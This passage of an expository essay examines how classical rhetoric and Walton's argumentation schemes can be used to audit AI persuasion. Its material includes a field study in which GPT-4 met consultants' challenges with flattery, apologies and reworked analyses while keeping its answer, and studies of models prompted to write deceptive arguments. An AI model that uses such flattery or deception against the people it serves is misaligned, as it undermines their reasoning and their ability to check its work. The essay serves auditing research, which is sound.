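# Classical rhetoric and argumentation theory as tools for auditing AI persuasion

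## Rhetoric, argument and the task of auditing AI persuasion

Auditing AI persuasion means systematically examining, against stated criteria, how a language model tries to change people's minds or how well it succeeds. A language model is the software that writes a chatbot's replies. Some auditors read those replies much as a teacher of rhetoric reads a speech, identifying the appeals and arguments in them. Others show the replies to people, or to a second model playing the part of a person, and record whether beliefs or behaviour change. The first method builds on work that began in ancient Greece, while the second comes from social science and, more recently, from the tests AI companies run before they release a model.

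*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) points out that models now match or exceed human persuaders in several settings. This has created a demand for audits, because a skill that helps with teaching or health advice also helps with fraud. Developers run some of the audits. Google DeepMind published manipulation results with its Gemini 3 Pro model, and its researchers Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) describe the methods in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies with the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation. Academic researchers build many of the tests, and some check whether different tests agree.

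### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour through communication. The persuader makes the attempt and the persuadee is the one addressed, and either may be a person or a model. Whether a model can intend anything is debatable, but researchers usually avoid the question in experiments by writing the goal into the model's instructions. The definition covers both a doctor explaining a blood test and a con artist deceiving a victim.

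Rational persuasion openly offers reasons and evidence that the listener can weigh. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or undermines the listener's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Coercion takes options away, whereas manipulation leaves every option open but corrupts how the person decides.

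These definitions are workable, but philosophers have not agreed on them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle imagines that Irving has failed to talk Tonya out of her plans by giving her reasons. Irving can still charm her, nag her, exaggerate the drawbacks of what she wants to do, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will disapprove, play up something she fears, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Most people would call most of these tactics manipulation, but it is much harder to say what they have in common. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits misdirection, but the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on. Others define it as trickery, the planting of a faulty belief or an unwarranted emotion, which excludes nagging. A third group defines it as pressure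 that falls short of coercion, which includes nagging but excludes a lie told without pressure.

Defining manipulation by its effect on reasoning, as here, also makes it hard to judge emotional appeals. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body appeal to the viewer's feelings and may convey no new information, yet they are not obviously manipulative. If some emotional appeals are legitimate, an auditor needs a way to tell which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer. Similarly, if Tonya is planning something seriously wrong, Irving may not be manipulating her by making her feel guilty about it.

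### Harm, propensity and efficacy

Manipulation can harm a listener through its process, by undermining their reasoning, and through its outcome, by leaving them worse off. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always involves process harm, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt works and whether the change runs against the listener's interests. If Irving guilt-trips Tonya and she shrugs it off, he has wronged her but caused no outcome harm. If he guilt-trips her into seeing a doctor, who catches an illness early, he has still undermined her reasoning, even though she ends up better off.

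Auditing a model only by its outcomes is difficult before release, because auditors can inspect the model's behaviour but cannot yet observe its future users. Experiments can partly fill this gap, but researchers may not inflict real harm on volunteers, so they use low-stakes substitutes. In one task set by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could give up part of a small bonus payment for a trial of a food supplement that, unknown to them, did not exist. Small effects still matter, partly because a harm that is slight for each user could add up across a society.

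Each kind of harm has a proxy measure. The proxy for process harm is propensity, which is how often a model makes manipulative moves. To measure it, the auditor needs a list of manipulative cues, which are observable moves in a reply that count as signs of attempted manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt or a false claim of urgency. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues and calculated the share of replies that contained at least one, so a reply with three cues counts once.

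Efficacy, the stand-in for outcome harm, is how far a model's messages change beliefs or behaviour. Measuring it requires a comparison group, because people also change their minds without talking to a chatbot. In the DeepMind experiments, the comparison group read one-sided information cards, and the researchers reported efficacy as an odds ratio. In a hypothetical example, if 40 of 100 people switched sides after talking to the model, the odds of switching would be 40 to 60, or two thirds. If 25 of 100 switched after reading the cards, the odds would be 25 to 75, or one third, so the odds ratio would be 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation made no difference compared with the cards.

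The researchers define this measure as persuasive efficacy because it counts every change of mind, whether a guilt trip or a sound argument caused it. Efficacy alone therefore cannot show that the model manipulated anyone. A model may also use manipulative cues in every reply without changing anyone's mind, so propensity alone cannot show that it persuaded anyone. The two measures were not reliably correlated in these experiments, so auditors have to state which one they are measuring.

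### Aristotle, Walton and the study of fallacies

Aristotle wrote the *Rhetoric* in the fourth century BCE as a text for lectures at his own school, according to the introduction to *On Rhetoric*, a modern translation. He defined rhetoric as "the faculty of observing in any given case the available means of persuasion". The three means available to a speech are making the speaker credible (ethos), putting the audience into a certain emotional state (pathos), and proving the point, or seeming to (logos). Modern writers use the Greek words somewhat more loosely than he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) explains that he had in mind speeches given in the political assembly, in the law court and at public ceremonies, and he wanted his students to be able to judge such speeches as well as make them. He thought a speaker should know how to argue both sides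 of a question, partly to refute an opponent who argues unfairly. He complained that rival handbooks taught little except how to work on a jury's feelings, and compared this to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He judged a speaker's skill by whether they found the best available case, even if they lost, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never be well.

Douglas Walton studied everyday arguments, which are seldom proofs. From the 1980s until his death in 2020, he developed what became one of the main approaches in the theory of argument (Lumer 2022). In *Argumentation Schemes*, the standard exposition since 2008, Walton, Reed and Macagno call everyday arguments defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept the conclusion for now and to give it up if new evidence tells against it. Logic textbooks had long classed appeals to expert opinion as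 fallacies, yet modern courts need experts on ballistics and DNA. Walton's remedy was to describe each common pattern of reasoning as an argumentation scheme and to attach critical questions that expose the ways in which an argument of that type can fail. If the person making the argument cannot answer an apt question, the argument is defeated, at least for the time being. The pairing of schemes with questions goes back to Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis. The 2008 book has sixty-five schemes. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in a paper also called *Argumentation Schemes*, trace the schemes back to Aristotle's "topics", his general principles for finding arguments. The modern versions began as practical aids for evaluating arguments, and in particular for teaching students to recognise a common form of argument and probe its weak points.

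The study of fallacies also starts with Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*. A fallacy is an argumentative move that seems acceptable but breaks a standard of good argument. Examples include crediting a tax cut with a fall in unemployment merely because the fall came afterwards, and concluding that you should own a car because everybody else does. Aristotle and nineteenth-century logicians such as John Stuart Mill saw learning such cases as self-defence against tempting mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies*, the subject then received little attention outside introductory textbooks while logicians turned to formal systems, and serious interest returned only in the later twentieth century. Irving Copi's 1961 textbook listed eighteen informal fallacies, which became the core of the list for many readers. AI researchers have since compiled longer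 lists for labelling text, called technique inventories here, which include loaded language, false urgency and other moves that need not be arguments. One of the inventories described in *Must Read*, a survey of research on persuasion and computing (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), groups forty techniques under thirteen headings and sorts them into ethical and unethical.

None of these scholars set out to measure psychological effects. Aristotle came closest, with chapters on anger, fear and pity, but he theorised about types of listener and ran no tests on them. The idea of a fallacy also involves a listener, since a bad argument must *seem* good to somebody. But textbook authors pick stock examples that make the mistake obvious, so these examples are a poor guide to how many readers would fall for it. One can teach speech-making, weigh an argument or expose a bad one without learning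 whether anyone changed their mind. Auditors who borrow the labels get a vocabulary that scholars have refined over centuries, but they need other evidence to make claims about effects.

### LLM judges and persuasion benchmarks

Most current audits study language models and also use them as tools. A large language model (LLM) judge is a model that an auditor prompts to label or score text in place of a human annotator. The auditor gives it a chatbot's reply and a definition of a technique such as an appeal to guilt, perhaps with a few worked examples, and asks whether the reply uses that technique. Auditors do this because an LLM judge can quickly process thousands of replies that would take a team of people weeks.

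A persuasion benchmark is a standard test that scores models on persuasion so that they can be compared. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine published methods and ran them on the same fifteen models. In one, the model under test plays a con artist and tries to talk a second model into donating money, and the score is the average donation in dollars. In another, it urges a simulated person to eat less meat, and the simulated person fills in a questionnaire about its intentions after the first and last rounds of the conversation. In some of the other methods, the model writes a short case for an argument, and an LLM judge compares it with a reference text and picks the winner, so there is no persuadee.

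The same kind of judge can therefore serve either style of audit. It analyzes the text when it marks an appeal to guilt, but stands in for an audience when it decides which of two passages is more persuasive. In that second role, its verdict is informative only to the extent that it resembles an audience. Benchmark scores also need careful interpretation because some models refuse to play the con artist. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuades nobody, so a low score may reflect a model's safeguards and reveal little about what it could do if it complied. How readily a model manipulates without being asked is a separate question.

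### An example reply

Suppose someone who has been sleeping badly asks a chatbot whether a supplement might help. The product, expert and reply below are invented.

> I'd go with Somnavel. Dr Helen Marsh, a sleep specialist, recommends it, and 87 per cent of the people who tried it slept better within two weeks. You owe it to your family to be rested and patient with them. The half-price offer ends tonight, so I'd order it now.

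Reading a reply like this one is a different task from testing it on listeners, and three disputed points affect how much an auditor can learn from reading it.

One question is whether the labels predict persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues observe that if manipulative cues correlated closely with changes of mind, an auditor could count the cues before a model's release and estimate the impact it would have afterwards. Without that correlation, the count would still record how the model behaved but would not predict its impact.

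It is also unclear whether text alone can reveal manipulation. Whether Irving's guilt trip is manipulative may depend on what Tonya was planning to do, and a transcript of his words might not include those plans.

The third dispute is whether two people, or a person and an LLM judge, will label the same reply the same way. If they don't, an audit can fail before the other two disputes come up.

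## The case for classifying replies by ethos, pathos and logos

Sorting a chatbot's reply by Aristotle's three appeals is the simplest way to audit its text, and the people who favour it do so mostly for practical reasons. It has only three categories, which many readers learned at school. Any attempt to persuade involves a speaker, a listener and a message, so auditors can use the same categories for a sales pitch, a political essay or a note to a sister. They can also label each turn of a conversation separately, which would show a model moving from figures to flattery, a change that a single score for the conversation would hide.

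The labels describe the kind of appeal a reply makes, and supporters of the method can use them without believing that pathos is bad and logos good. An accurate but frightening warning about smoking is pathos, for example, and an invented statistic is logos. The labels help an auditor decide what to examine more closely, such as a model that makes more emotional appeals to one group of users than to another.

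### How to label a reply

The auditor first decides how much text to label at a time. Sentence-level labels show where an appeal occurs but leave out its context, and a label for a whole dialogue doesn't record the order of events. Labelling each reply by the model is a reasonable compromise. Whatever the length of the passage, annotators should be able to give it several labels or none, because even one sentence can cite a figure and frighten the reader at the same time.

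The next step is to write definitions of ethos, pathos and logos, which takes more work than the familiar terms suggest. Ji, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalizable Rhetorical Strategy Annotation Model Using LLM-based Debate Simulation and Labelling*, point out that earlier studies used "logos" sometimes for evidence and sometimes for logical reasoning, so their counts are hard to compare. They therefore defined the two separately. Their 355 human annotators had to complete training and a comprehension quiz before labelling anything, and the researchers used only texts that at least three people had rated.

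The last step is to count the labels under each condition the audit compares, such as replies before and after a user objects. A total means little on its own, since a condolence letter will contain more pathos than a tax guide no matter who writes it. The auditor therefore needs two sets of replies that differ in only one respect.

The invented reply about the sleep supplement has four sentences. "I'd go with Somnavel" offers no reason, so most annotators would probably leave it unlabelled. The sentence about Dr Marsh and the 87 per cent is ethos for the specialist and logos for the figure. The reminder of what the user owes their family is pathos. The half-price offer is logos because it gives a reason to buy now, and pathos because it hurries the reader. Counting by sentence gives one ethos label, two logos and two pathos. Counting by turn records each type of appeal only once, so a reply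 with one expert, one figure and a dozen appeals to guilt would get the same result.

Even this short example requires an auditor to decide how to classify the reference to Dr Marsh. Ethos in Aristotle's sense is the speaker's credibility, and she is not the speaker. Ji and colleagues would count the reference as evidence, since their definition of an empirical argument includes citations to sources. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats credentials and claims of expertise as ethos. Either rule is defensible, but switching rules partway through an audit would make tactics appear to change when they had not.

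Now suppose the user asks where the 87 per cent comes from. The chatbot calls this a great question, apologises for being unclear, and says that "we" both want the user to sleep properly again. It gives no evidence, so an annotator would record pathos, perhaps ethos, and no logos. The method's supporters most want to catch this kind of shift, and a field study has looked for it.

### Persuasion bombing

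Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Some of them tried to validate the model's answers, as most guidance on using AI at work recommends, by asking for justification, pointing out inconsistencies or disagreeing outright. The researchers call the model's response to these attempts "persuasion bombing".

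Published accounts of the study give different numbers, apparently because they count different groups. Stackpole (2026), in the Harvard Business Review, reports 244 consultants. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an article from MIT's business school, reports that 72 consultants tried to validate GPT-4's output and that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts in all. *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You*, a secondary summary from Skills4Good AI, counts 132 validation attempts and reports that the model escalated every time. If that count is right, the finding rests on an average of fewer than two attempts per person, and most of the prompts were ordinary work.

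The researchers sorted GPT-4's tactics under the three appeals. Ethos covered replies that presented the model as a reliable analyst by apologising for an error while calling it minor, laying out its calculations in full, or attributing the problem to data the consultant had not supplied. Logos covered comparisons backed by data, precise-looking figures, and repeated reworkings of the analysis that all supported the original answer. Pathos included echoing the consultant's wording, telling them they were correct, using "we", and sounding confident about the outcome.

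GPT-4's mix of appeals changed as a consultant kept challenging its recommendation. It first responded with many statistics supporting the recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* mentions large volumes of unrequested data and analysis. After further pushback, GPT-4 apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of effort and transparency, but it kept the same recommendation. If the consultant still objected, it combined a wider range of appeals, making claims about its credibility, restating its logic and building rapport. Most of these replies would look like ordinary politeness or analysis if one read them singly, and the pattern appears only when somebody labels them in order.

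Some of the groupings are debatable. Laying out calculations counts as ethos here, although many annotators would call it logos. Apologies are also listed under ethos, yet Walsh describes them as part of a more emotional register when recounting how the conversations escalated. An apology can plausibly appeal to both ethos and pathos, which is a good reason to allow several labels. It also means that the apparent shift from one appeal to another depends partly on how the researchers classified apologies.

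It is also hard to tell how much of the change the pushback caused, because long conversations may become warmer and wordier anyway. To find out, one would have to label equally long conversations in which nobody objected. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, blames the model's behaviour on a design that favours adoption and "stickiness", which is plausible, but labelling transcripts cannot establish it. Randazzo worries that a consultant may be persuaded, or just worn down, and accept the output, but the labels measure only the model's tendency to use persuasion. To show how often consultants gave in, one would have to look at their final recommendations.

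GPT-4 is also very old by the field's standards, and as of December 2026 no one appears to have published a repetition of the study on a newer model. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) comes closest. It tests whether models change their stance over several turns of pushback, both corrective and misleading. This is a useful complement, because a model that gives way to every objection is as unhelpful to a consultant as one that never does. But whether a model keeps its answer is a separate question from which appeals it uses to defend it.

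Yeo and colleagues applied the three appeals to newer models, though only in single messages. They took 840 deceptive arguments that Anthropic's Claude models had written for an earlier study and added 840 from each of three other families, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, making 3,360 in all. All the models had instructions to persuade and were free to deceive. Human and LLM coders described the main deceptive pattern in each argument, and experts then reduced 79 candidate strategies to eight and grouped them under logos, pathos and ethos. The researchers also needed a second set of categories, covering whether a message falsifies information, conceals it or makes it ambiguous. Dr Marsh's 87 per cent shows why, since it counts as logos whether a trial produced the figure or the chatbot made it up.

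### Downes's objections

The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), who read about the BCG study, considers both the rhetoric and the AI in it dated, since the rhetoric goes back to the Greeks and the AI is GPT-4. He doubts that the business case has a correct answer, and says a business student might well defend their own approach against a professor. In his view, a model asked to "validate" its answer responds as people do, as its makers designed it to.

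He is right about the model. The study is evidence about GPT-4 and does not estimate how often current models escalate. The age of the rhetorical categories matters less. They sometimes miss things that newer ones would catch, but the remedy is to refine them, as Ji and colleagues did with logos.

The lack of a known correct answer is a more serious problem. An auditor can count apologies and statistics without knowing which clothing brand was the best investment, but whether the replies were at fault depends largely on whether GPT-4 was wrong when the consultants challenged it. Walsh writes that the model pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, which presupposes that the correct answer is known. If GPT-4 was right, it served the consultants well by defending its suggestions, and those who gave in were better off.

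The labels provide the best reply to Downes's claim that GPT-4 merely did as it was told. A request to justify an answer is a request for reasons. If GPT-4 had responded only with better arguments, Downes would have a strong case. But it also complimented the consultants and talked of partnership, neither of which justifies an answer, and it did so when they were pressing hardest on the substance. Downes could answer that people also apologise and flatter when challenged, but that is no more useful to a consultant checking an analysis when it comes from a person.

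### Messages to women and to men

The BCG researchers had no control over what the consultants typed, so no two conversations were alike. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording by writing pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender. One pair was for a persuasive message about swapping lunch shifts, addressed to "my female coworker" in one version and "my male coworker" in the other. The researchers gave 13 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, 150 pairs for personal messages and 150 for political arguments. They dropped three models, including GPT-5, from the political half because those models refused so many of the requests.

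GPT-4o, acting as a judge, compared the two replies in each pair on 19 categories. These included the three appeals, six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, and tones such as "direct" and "affectionate". For each category, it scored which reply had more of it, on a scale from −3 to 3. LLM judges tend to favour a reply because of its position, so GPT-4o scored each pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the two scores. If it rated the reply to the woman 2 points higher on pathos when that reply came first and 1 point higher when it came second, the pair would score 1.5. The average over all pairs shows which way a model leans in that category. Adding up the 19 averages, ignoring their signs, gives the model's total gender gap.

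The gap varied in size between models but was in the same direction for all of them. Replies meant for women contained more pathos and were more affectionate, polite and concerned with relationships, while replies meant for men contained more logos and were more direct. Ethos did not consistently differ between the two. When Llama 3.3 wrote to a brother about learning a language together, it called the idea a game-changer for their careers. Its message to a sister was about spending quality time together. Neither message is objectionable, so an auditor would find no problem by reading only one of them.

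A gender stereotype in the judge could have produced the same result, so the researchers checked for one using Llama 3.3's replies. They replaced words like "man" and "woman" with neutral ones and ran the judge again. Its findings hardly changed, with a correlation of about 0.99 (1 would mean an identical ranking of the 19 categories). A different judge model gave correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Human readers also more often picked the reply written for a woman as the warmer one. But to spare them from scoring 19 categories, the researchers asked broad questions that grouped emotion with warmth and togetherness, so the answers confirm the overall pattern better than the judge's use of "pathos" in particular.

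The same method works for other comparisons. In one, the request gave either a sincere reason ("because I want to spend quality time together") or a fake one ("pretending that I want to"). Some models wrote much the same message either way, but overall the judge found more pathos and playfulness when the reason was fake and more formality when it was sincere. In another, GPT-5-mini answered in 15 more languages, and the gender pattern largely held. The researchers did not examine whether the extra pathos works better on women or on anyone else. They also acknowledge that their categories come from Western theories and may miss ways of persuading that matter elsewhere, which is a problem for the claim that the three appeals fit any text.

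### A classifier trained on simulated debates

Paired requests make for a fair comparison, but a large model still has to judge every reply. Ji and colleagues wanted a small classifier that could label any amount of text with little compute, and they replaced the three appeals with four kinds of argument. A causal argument is based on the predicted good or bad consequences of an action, and an empirical one on evidence such as statistics, anecdotes or citations. An emotional argument uses stirring language to express or evoke feelings, and a moral one appeals to right and wrong, duty or the greater good. The first two kinds are subdivisions of logos, and the last two of pathos. The sentence "You owe it to your family" would count as moral and perhaps also emotional.

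To create training data, the researchers had language models debate 146 controversial topics, telling them in each debate to use or avoid one kind of argument. Another model checked whether the debaters had complied and could send an argument back for revision up to twice. This produced 11,420 arguments of about 63 words each. Five copies of GPT-4o, each playing an American with a different combination of age, sex, race, education and party, rated every argument for all four strategies on a five-point scale. The researchers then used the average ratings to train the classifier, which was based on RoBERTa, a language model small enough to run with little computing power.

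The classifier's scores on arguments it had not seen correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on the strategy. Correlations with human ratings were lower, from 0.61 for causal arguments to 0.73 for moral ones. The human raters often disagreed, so their average is a rough standard. Still, an auditor should pay more attention to the human correlations, since close agreement with GPT-4o mainly shows that the small classifier has learned to imitate the larger model.

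Ji and colleagues then ran the classifier on 3,307 arguments from American presidential debates between 1960 and 2020. Emotional appeals increased over the period and empirical arguments declined. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the difference between the emotional and moral scores and the causal and empirical scores shifted by 0.0025 a year. That is about 0.1 over forty years, too slow to notice by comparing one election with the next. The same approach could track changes across successive versions of a chatbot. In a separate test, adding the four scores slightly improved predictions of how persuasive people found an argument.

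The classifier has two drawbacks for auditors. It measures the form of an argument but not its quality, so a high score for causal argument is no sign of good reasoning. In a collection of fallacies from presidential debates, passages that people had labelled as slippery slopes scored 0.41 higher on causal argument than the other passages, which is correct under the definition because a slippery slope does predict consequences. The classifier also does worse outside debates. Requests for charity that people had labelled as logical appeals scored only 0.05 higher on causal argument than other requests, and a chatbot recommending a sleep supplement has more in common with a charity appeal than with a debate.

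The four-part scheme would also miss most of what GPT-4 did to the consultants. It makes logos more precise but has no category for ethos, the appeal that seems most characteristic of chatbots under pressure. The only part of ethos it covers is citing sources, which it counts as evidence. Apologising for an error while calling it minor fits none of the four definitions well.

### ChatGPT's essays and their readers

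An audit can also study the labelled text and its readers together. Yeo and colleagues did so in an experiment with 602 people, using arguments written to use each of their eight deceptive strategies. In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) did not tell the model what rhetoric to use. They had 62 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome paste a fixed prompt into ChatGPT, requesting an essay of about 3,000 characters that took a position. Half the students requested an essay on whether society should encourage the use of robots to care for the elderly, and the other half on whether a four-day working week raises or lowers productivity. All the students answered a survey before and after reading the essay.

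The essays were very similar. Most of those about robots had six paragraphs: an introduction with the thesis, two paragraphs of support, two that raised and answered objections, and a conclusion that repeated the thesis. Nearly all opened with a clause such as "As populations age". The essays had a neutral tone, cited population figures from the World Health Organization, and used few noticeable metaphors. An annotator would label nearly every sentence "logos".

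Such a count would miss the one-sided choice of arguments that Raffini and colleagues noticed behind the essays' neutral tone. The essays raise objections only to dismiss them, sometimes weakly. One essay concedes that machines cannot replace human warmth, then says that this merely calls for a balanced approach, which does not answer the objection. An auditor has to read the whole essay to see these problems.

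Among the students who read about robots, 16 saw more benefits afterwards, 12 reported no change and 2 saw fewer. (Elsewhere the paper gives 18 and 12.) Only 9 became less worried, while 7 became more worried and 14 reported no change. Agreement that robots could help elderly people at home fell from 3.8 to 3.6 out of 5. For the four-day week, 16 saw more benefits and 15 reported no change. Only 3 became more worried.

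The researchers suggest that the essays about robots used heavier rhetoric and avoided the ethical problems, and that readers trusted them less as a result. This design cannot test that explanation. The two groups read about different subjects, and care of the elderly is likely to stir stronger feelings than office hours, as the researchers acknowledge. Nobody read a plainer essay about robots, and there was no control group without an essay. A combined audit therefore needs two versions of the same case that differ in their rhetoric.

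### Can a machine have ethos?

In a later paper, *An Ethical and Rhetorical Framework to Analyze LLM-generated Texts*, the same group (Raffini, Macori and colleagues, 2026) argue that classical rhetoric assumes a person who chooses words for a purpose, and that with a language model there is no such person to study. They therefore switched from asking what the speaker is trying to do to classifying how the language may affect a reader. Their scheme has ten functions, including trustworthiness, emphasis, fairness and proximity (a feeling of closeness between text and reader), and a table links each function to figures of speech. Two of the researchers read ten of the ChatGPT essays together, agreed on every figure they found, and added up the totals.

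Trustworthiness, which they compare to classical ethos, scored 132, from 57 lists, 45 passages that build to a climax, 18 cases of raising an objection and answering it, and 12 maxims. Emphasis scored highest, at 201, and the researchers conclude that the essays put persuasion ahead of content. But the ranking partly reflects how the table assigns figures to categories. Of the 14 figures they found, eight count towards emphasis and only four towards trustworthiness, and each list adds a point to both. Their close reading of the essays is more convincing. The answers to objections were often circular and the maxims were mostly clichés, so the essays sounded trustworthy without giving readers a reason to trust them.

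Raffini and colleagues insist that people should do this reading because, they argue, no person is accountable for the interpretation when one model grades another. Pauli and colleagues, like Ji and colleagues, accepted LLM judges because thousands of comparisons would have exhausted human readers, and two experts conferring over ten essays could not have found the gender pattern.

Whether a machine has ethos depends on what the word covers. Aristotle wanted the speech itself to make the speaker seem sensible, decent and well disposed towards the audience, whatever their reputation beforehand. A chatbot's reply can do that, as GPT-4's replies do with their neat calculations and gracious apologies. A message can also persuade without a known author. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes an experiment in which readers were not told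 whether a person or an AI had written each political message, and both kinds shifted their opinions to a similar degree.

But ethos also means character, and listeners rely on character partly because a person has to answer for what they say. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) examines this aspect of ethos using the ideas of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It argues that a chatbot falls short of being a proper partner in discussion because it adapts to what the user types but does not reflect on its own norms and revise them, though it still affects how users deliberate. Hinton (2025), in *Towards an Ethos of Machines*, is readier to treat language models as rhetors, or speakers in the rhetorical sense, and introduces the term "zero persona" for the creators and stakeholders behind them. On that account, anyone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice should also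 consider the company that built it.

An auditor can label ethos without settling the philosophical questions by marking each place where a reply appeals to credibility and then checking what supports that appeal. Using this method, a careful annotator might go back and label "I'd go with Somnavel" in the supplement example as ethos, although the sentence first seemed to contain no appeal. If a friend who had also slept badly said those words, experience would make them credible, but the chatbot has no experience of sleeping badly.

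## The case for Walton's argumentation schemes and critical questions

The support for an appeal to credibility is easier to check with a list of things to look for, which the label "ethos" doesn't provide. "Dr Marsh recommends it" and "my neighbour's hairdresser recommends it" both get that label because both rely on somebody's credibility, although most people would give them very different weight. People who favour Walton's argumentation schemes would sort arguments more finely, by their pattern of reasoning, and ask the critical questions that go with each pattern.

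The schemes also help when the auditor doesn't know the right answer, as in the study of GPT-4 and the management consultants. An auditor with a list of critical questions could still have found that a recommendation relied on an unnamed source or left out an obvious alternative.

### Defeasible reasoning

Some arguments are conclusive. If every sleep specialist is a doctor and Helen Marsh is a sleep specialist, then she is a doctor, and nothing else we learn can change that while both premises are true. Everyday arguments rarely work like this. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which Harry was born in Bermuda and is therefore presumably a British subject. The law made an exception for people whose parents were both foreigners, so anyone who learns that Harry's were should withdraw the conclusion, even though he was born in Bermuda.

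This is defeasible reasoning, and such an argument can fail in three ways. A premise may be false, as it would be if Harry was born in Boston. An exception may break the link between premise and conclusion, as his parents' nationality does. Or separate evidence may show that the conclusion is wrong, such as a record that Harry later gave up his British nationality. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) point out in *Critical Questions Generation* that asking critical questions requires less knowledge than writing a counterargument, because the questioner doesn't have to know the answers.

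Critical questions give an auditor a standard between demanding proof and accepting any reason at all. Nearly all the advice a chatbot gives is defeasible, meaning that new information could overturn it. The same is true of good doctors' advice, so an auditor who demanded proof would have to reject both. Accepting any reason at all would let the supplement advertisement pass.

### Dr Marsh's recommendation

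In Walton, Reed and Macagno's version, the argument from expert opinion has two premises: a source is an expert in the field a claim belongs to, and the source asserts that claim. The conclusion is that the claim is true, or at least reasonable to accept for now. In the supplement reply, Dr Marsh is an expert on sleep and recommends Somnavel, so Somnavel presumably helps people sleep. The chatbot never states that conclusion, so the auditor has to supply it before testing the argument.

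Six critical questions come with this scheme.

| Critical question | What the reply contains | What the auditor would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is she as an expert? | A job title, "sleep specialist" | Whether she exists, and her qualifications |
| Field: is she an expert in the field of this claim? | The right general area | Whether she knows about supplements |
| Opinion: what did she say that implies the claim? | "Recommends it", with no quotation | Her actual words, and which patients she meant |
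| Trustworthiness: is she honest and unbiased? | Nothing | Whether the manufacturer pays her |
| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Nothing | What other specialists advise |
| Backup evidence: does she base her view on evidence? | A figure of 87 per cent, not clearly connected to her | Where the figure comes from, and whether she relied on it |

The reply alone doesn't fully answer any of the six questions. It comes closest to answering the one about her field, but a specialist who operates on people with breathing problems may know little about pills. The sixth question is the most awkward, because the 87 per cent comes straight after the recommendation and many readers would assume it was her reason.

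An auditor needs only the reply to notice the gaps, so they could do it for thousands of replies. Finding out whether a gap hides a problem takes research, such as a search of the medical register. If the manufacturer is paying Dr Marsh, Somnavel may still work, but her recommendation is weak evidence that it does. If she is an independent researcher with a good trial to support her, the chatbot has made a reasonable argument but kept it short. On this view, a fallacious appeal to authority is an ordinary argument from expert opinion that fails one of its critical questions.

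### The half-price offer and the 87 per cent

The last sentence of the reply is an argument from consequences. Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli sets out the positive version in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Castagna, Mumford and colleagues, 2022). Its premise is that an action would plausibly have good results, and its conclusion is that someone should take it. The critical questions are how likely the results are, what evidence supports them, and whether the action would also have bad results. If the offer is genuine, the user will certainly save money on the purchase, so the argument does well on the first two. It does worse on the third, since a user who orders tonight may pay for something useless and has no time to ask a pharmacist. The auditor also can't tell from the reply whether the offer really ends tonight.

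An argument from popular opinion concludes that a claim is true because most people accept it. The scheme doesn't apply to the chatbot's 87 per cent figure, which reports how many people slept better, not what they believe. It would apply if the chatbot had written that 87 per cent of users "say it works". Calvo Figueras and Agerri give two questions for such arguments: what shows that people generally accept the claim, and is there good reason to doubt it anyway?

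As written, the sentence is an argument from correlation to cause. Chang and Chang's questions for that scheme include whether some third factor could explain the correlation. One obvious candidate is time, because people often try a remedy when their sleep is at its worst, and many would have slept better two weeks later without it. The auditor would therefore want to know how many people improved while taking nothing. The original sentence and the reworded one would both be logos under Aristotle's appeals, and an auditor couldn't tell from that label that they need different checks.

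Even the most emotional line in the reply, "You owe it to your family", can be analyzed this way. An auditor could treat it as practical reasoning, in which a speaker recommends an action as a means to a goal. The goal here is to be patient with one's family, and the relevant critical question is whether there are other ways to achieve it, such as drinking less coffee. The auditor can ask that without first deciding whether an appeal to duty is manipulative.

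### Choosing the scheme

Annotators can't realistically compare every sentence with all of the roughly sixty schemes. The Argument Scheme Key, which Jacky Visser, Walton and others published in 2021, reduces the work to a series of either-or choices, like the keys botanists use to identify plants.

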